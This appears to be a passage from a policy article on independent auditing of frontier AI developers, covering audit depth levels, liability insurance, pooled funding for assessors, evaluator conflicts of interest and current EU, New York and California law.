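| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
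| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

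They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. In January 2026 they judged the third very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. OpenAI's November agreements fall somewhere between the first two. Evaluators can examine training records over several months but don't get the second level's interviews with staff across safety, security, policy and product.

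The levels would make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full audit. Deeper audits would also require more independent auditors. A second-level auditor would need several sources of income and would have to wait before moving to or from a developer, and a third-level auditor would have to be paid by someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States. Several of them work for evaluation groups or for an AI insurance firm, so they too have an interest in the plan.

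### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that wrongly judged a system safe would have to pay for the harm, whereas a verifier might lose only some reputation. An insurer that called every system dangerous would lose customers to cheaper rivals, so unlike most other overseers, insurers have a reason to avoid both false alarms and missed dangers.

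The method has worked for steam boilers. After a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the association grew into the TÜV inspection companies (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and a single explosion could not bankrupt the whole industry.

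An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any insurance policy would pay. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, and a thorough inspection would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection would save the public $500 million a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would not spend $10 million on the inspection, though the public would want it to.

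Insurers may also prefer not to cover AI risks. Some have asked regulators to let them exclude these risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly. Insurance seems most promising for common, limited harms, such as fraud or data leaks, where insurers can learn from claims. It is a weaker check on the rare disasters that worry most people who write about frontier AI.

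### Shared funds and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose a different way to cut the financial link between AI companies and their assessors. Each company would pay into a common fund, which would select, pay and rotate the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

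The proposed fund resembles the Gujarat reform, but some differences could weaken it. The fund would choose its assessors, whereas Gujarat assigned them at random, so companies could still try to influence whoever makes the selection. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money. Companies that can stop contributing keep some leverage, which a compulsory levy would remove. The fund alone also wouldn't provide back-checks.

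Finding enough qualified auditors looks harder than funding them. One company's contribution could pay for between ten and 50 second-level audits a year, at roughly $1 million each. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide probably worked full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026. Evaluation groups also specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo mainly studies deception. A lottery would have to draw from the groups able to do a particular audit, and there may be only two or three.

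### How independent are the evaluators?

Random assignment also helps less if all the candidates share the same ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that they do. He traces money from billionaires who invested in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluation groups. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that has given heavily to work on AI risk. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. He asks whether the public would trust an oil-safety group with the same links to oil companies.

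Some people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it.

Bak-Coleman found gaps in that too, which he lists in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026):

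- **Employment.** The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about jobs they have just left or hope to get. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.
- **Competitors.** The standard requires disclosure of a rival's shares in an evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid a rival from controlling it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control.
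- **Donors.** An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- **Future access.** No rule in the standard can remove an evaluator's wish for the company to invite it back.

One of his examples concerns METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He cites the report's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than that question required. METR's policy sets a broader test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

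A job offer is a clear conflict of interest and would be easy to add to the checklist. The effect of shared funding is harder to predict. A donor who owns AI shares may want reassuring results, while one who fears that AI will cause a disaster may be more inclined to believe alarming ones. Bak-Coleman maps the connections but doesn't test whether better-connected evaluators reach different verdicts. His argument is strongest on public trust, which can suffer even if the verdicts are sound.

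Disclosing conflicts of interest made the advice worse in the first coin-jar experiment, so a standard that relies on evaluators to list their conflicts may be less effective than one that keeps conflicted people off the team. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover both disclosure and cooling-off periods.

Most of the people who best understand how frontier models are trained have worked for one of a few companies, and Li's study of NIH reviewers suggests that excluding everyone with close ties could make the verdicts worse. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology instead let experts with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluation group could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain how a monitoring system works but not rate it.

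### The companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons not to give access to everyone who asks. Each additional person with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or training methods could leak them or become a target for thieves. Staff also have to spend time preparing data and answering questions. Apollo Research, an evaluator, accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outside group can feasibly learn.

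The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most valuable for models near a dangerous level of ability, and for highly specialised or classified subjects in which developers may lack data or expertise. On this view, companies should bring in outsiders for particular skills and keep general oversight with their own staff and boards.

Evaluators, like developers, have information they need to keep private. If a developer sees their test questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test stops measuring anything useful. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluation needs to protect both sides' private information.

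Companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict contracts, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises. Apollo Research makes the stronger point that a third party can examine the secrets and publish only its conclusion. Confidentiality is then a reason to want a trusted outsider, because nobody else can vouch for evidence that the public will never see.

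Security is a good reason for OpenAI's requirements that evaluators be screened and work on site. It is a weaker reason for the company's limits on which employees can talk to evaluators it has already screened.

### Government testers and current law

A government body doesn't need a developer's money, and a legislature can give it powers that no private evaluator has. Without those powers, it faces the same limits as a private evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. Governments can also have a stake in the outcome, for example if they use the models or want their country's AI companies to succeed.

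The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. Draft rules would specify that this includes a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on the draft in April. This is close to what the evaluators requested in their open letter, except that under the EU rules the company could not choose or dismiss the evaluator.

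Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, both before and after release. Each company picks its own evaluator, and can go without one if it fails to find someone qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Signing is voluntary, though it makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

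New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but it will not require them to hire an independent auditor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each major release, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though a company could comply by reporting that it used none.

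The California law also protects employees who work on safety if they warn of a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover disclosures to private evaluators such as METR, even when the company has invited them in.
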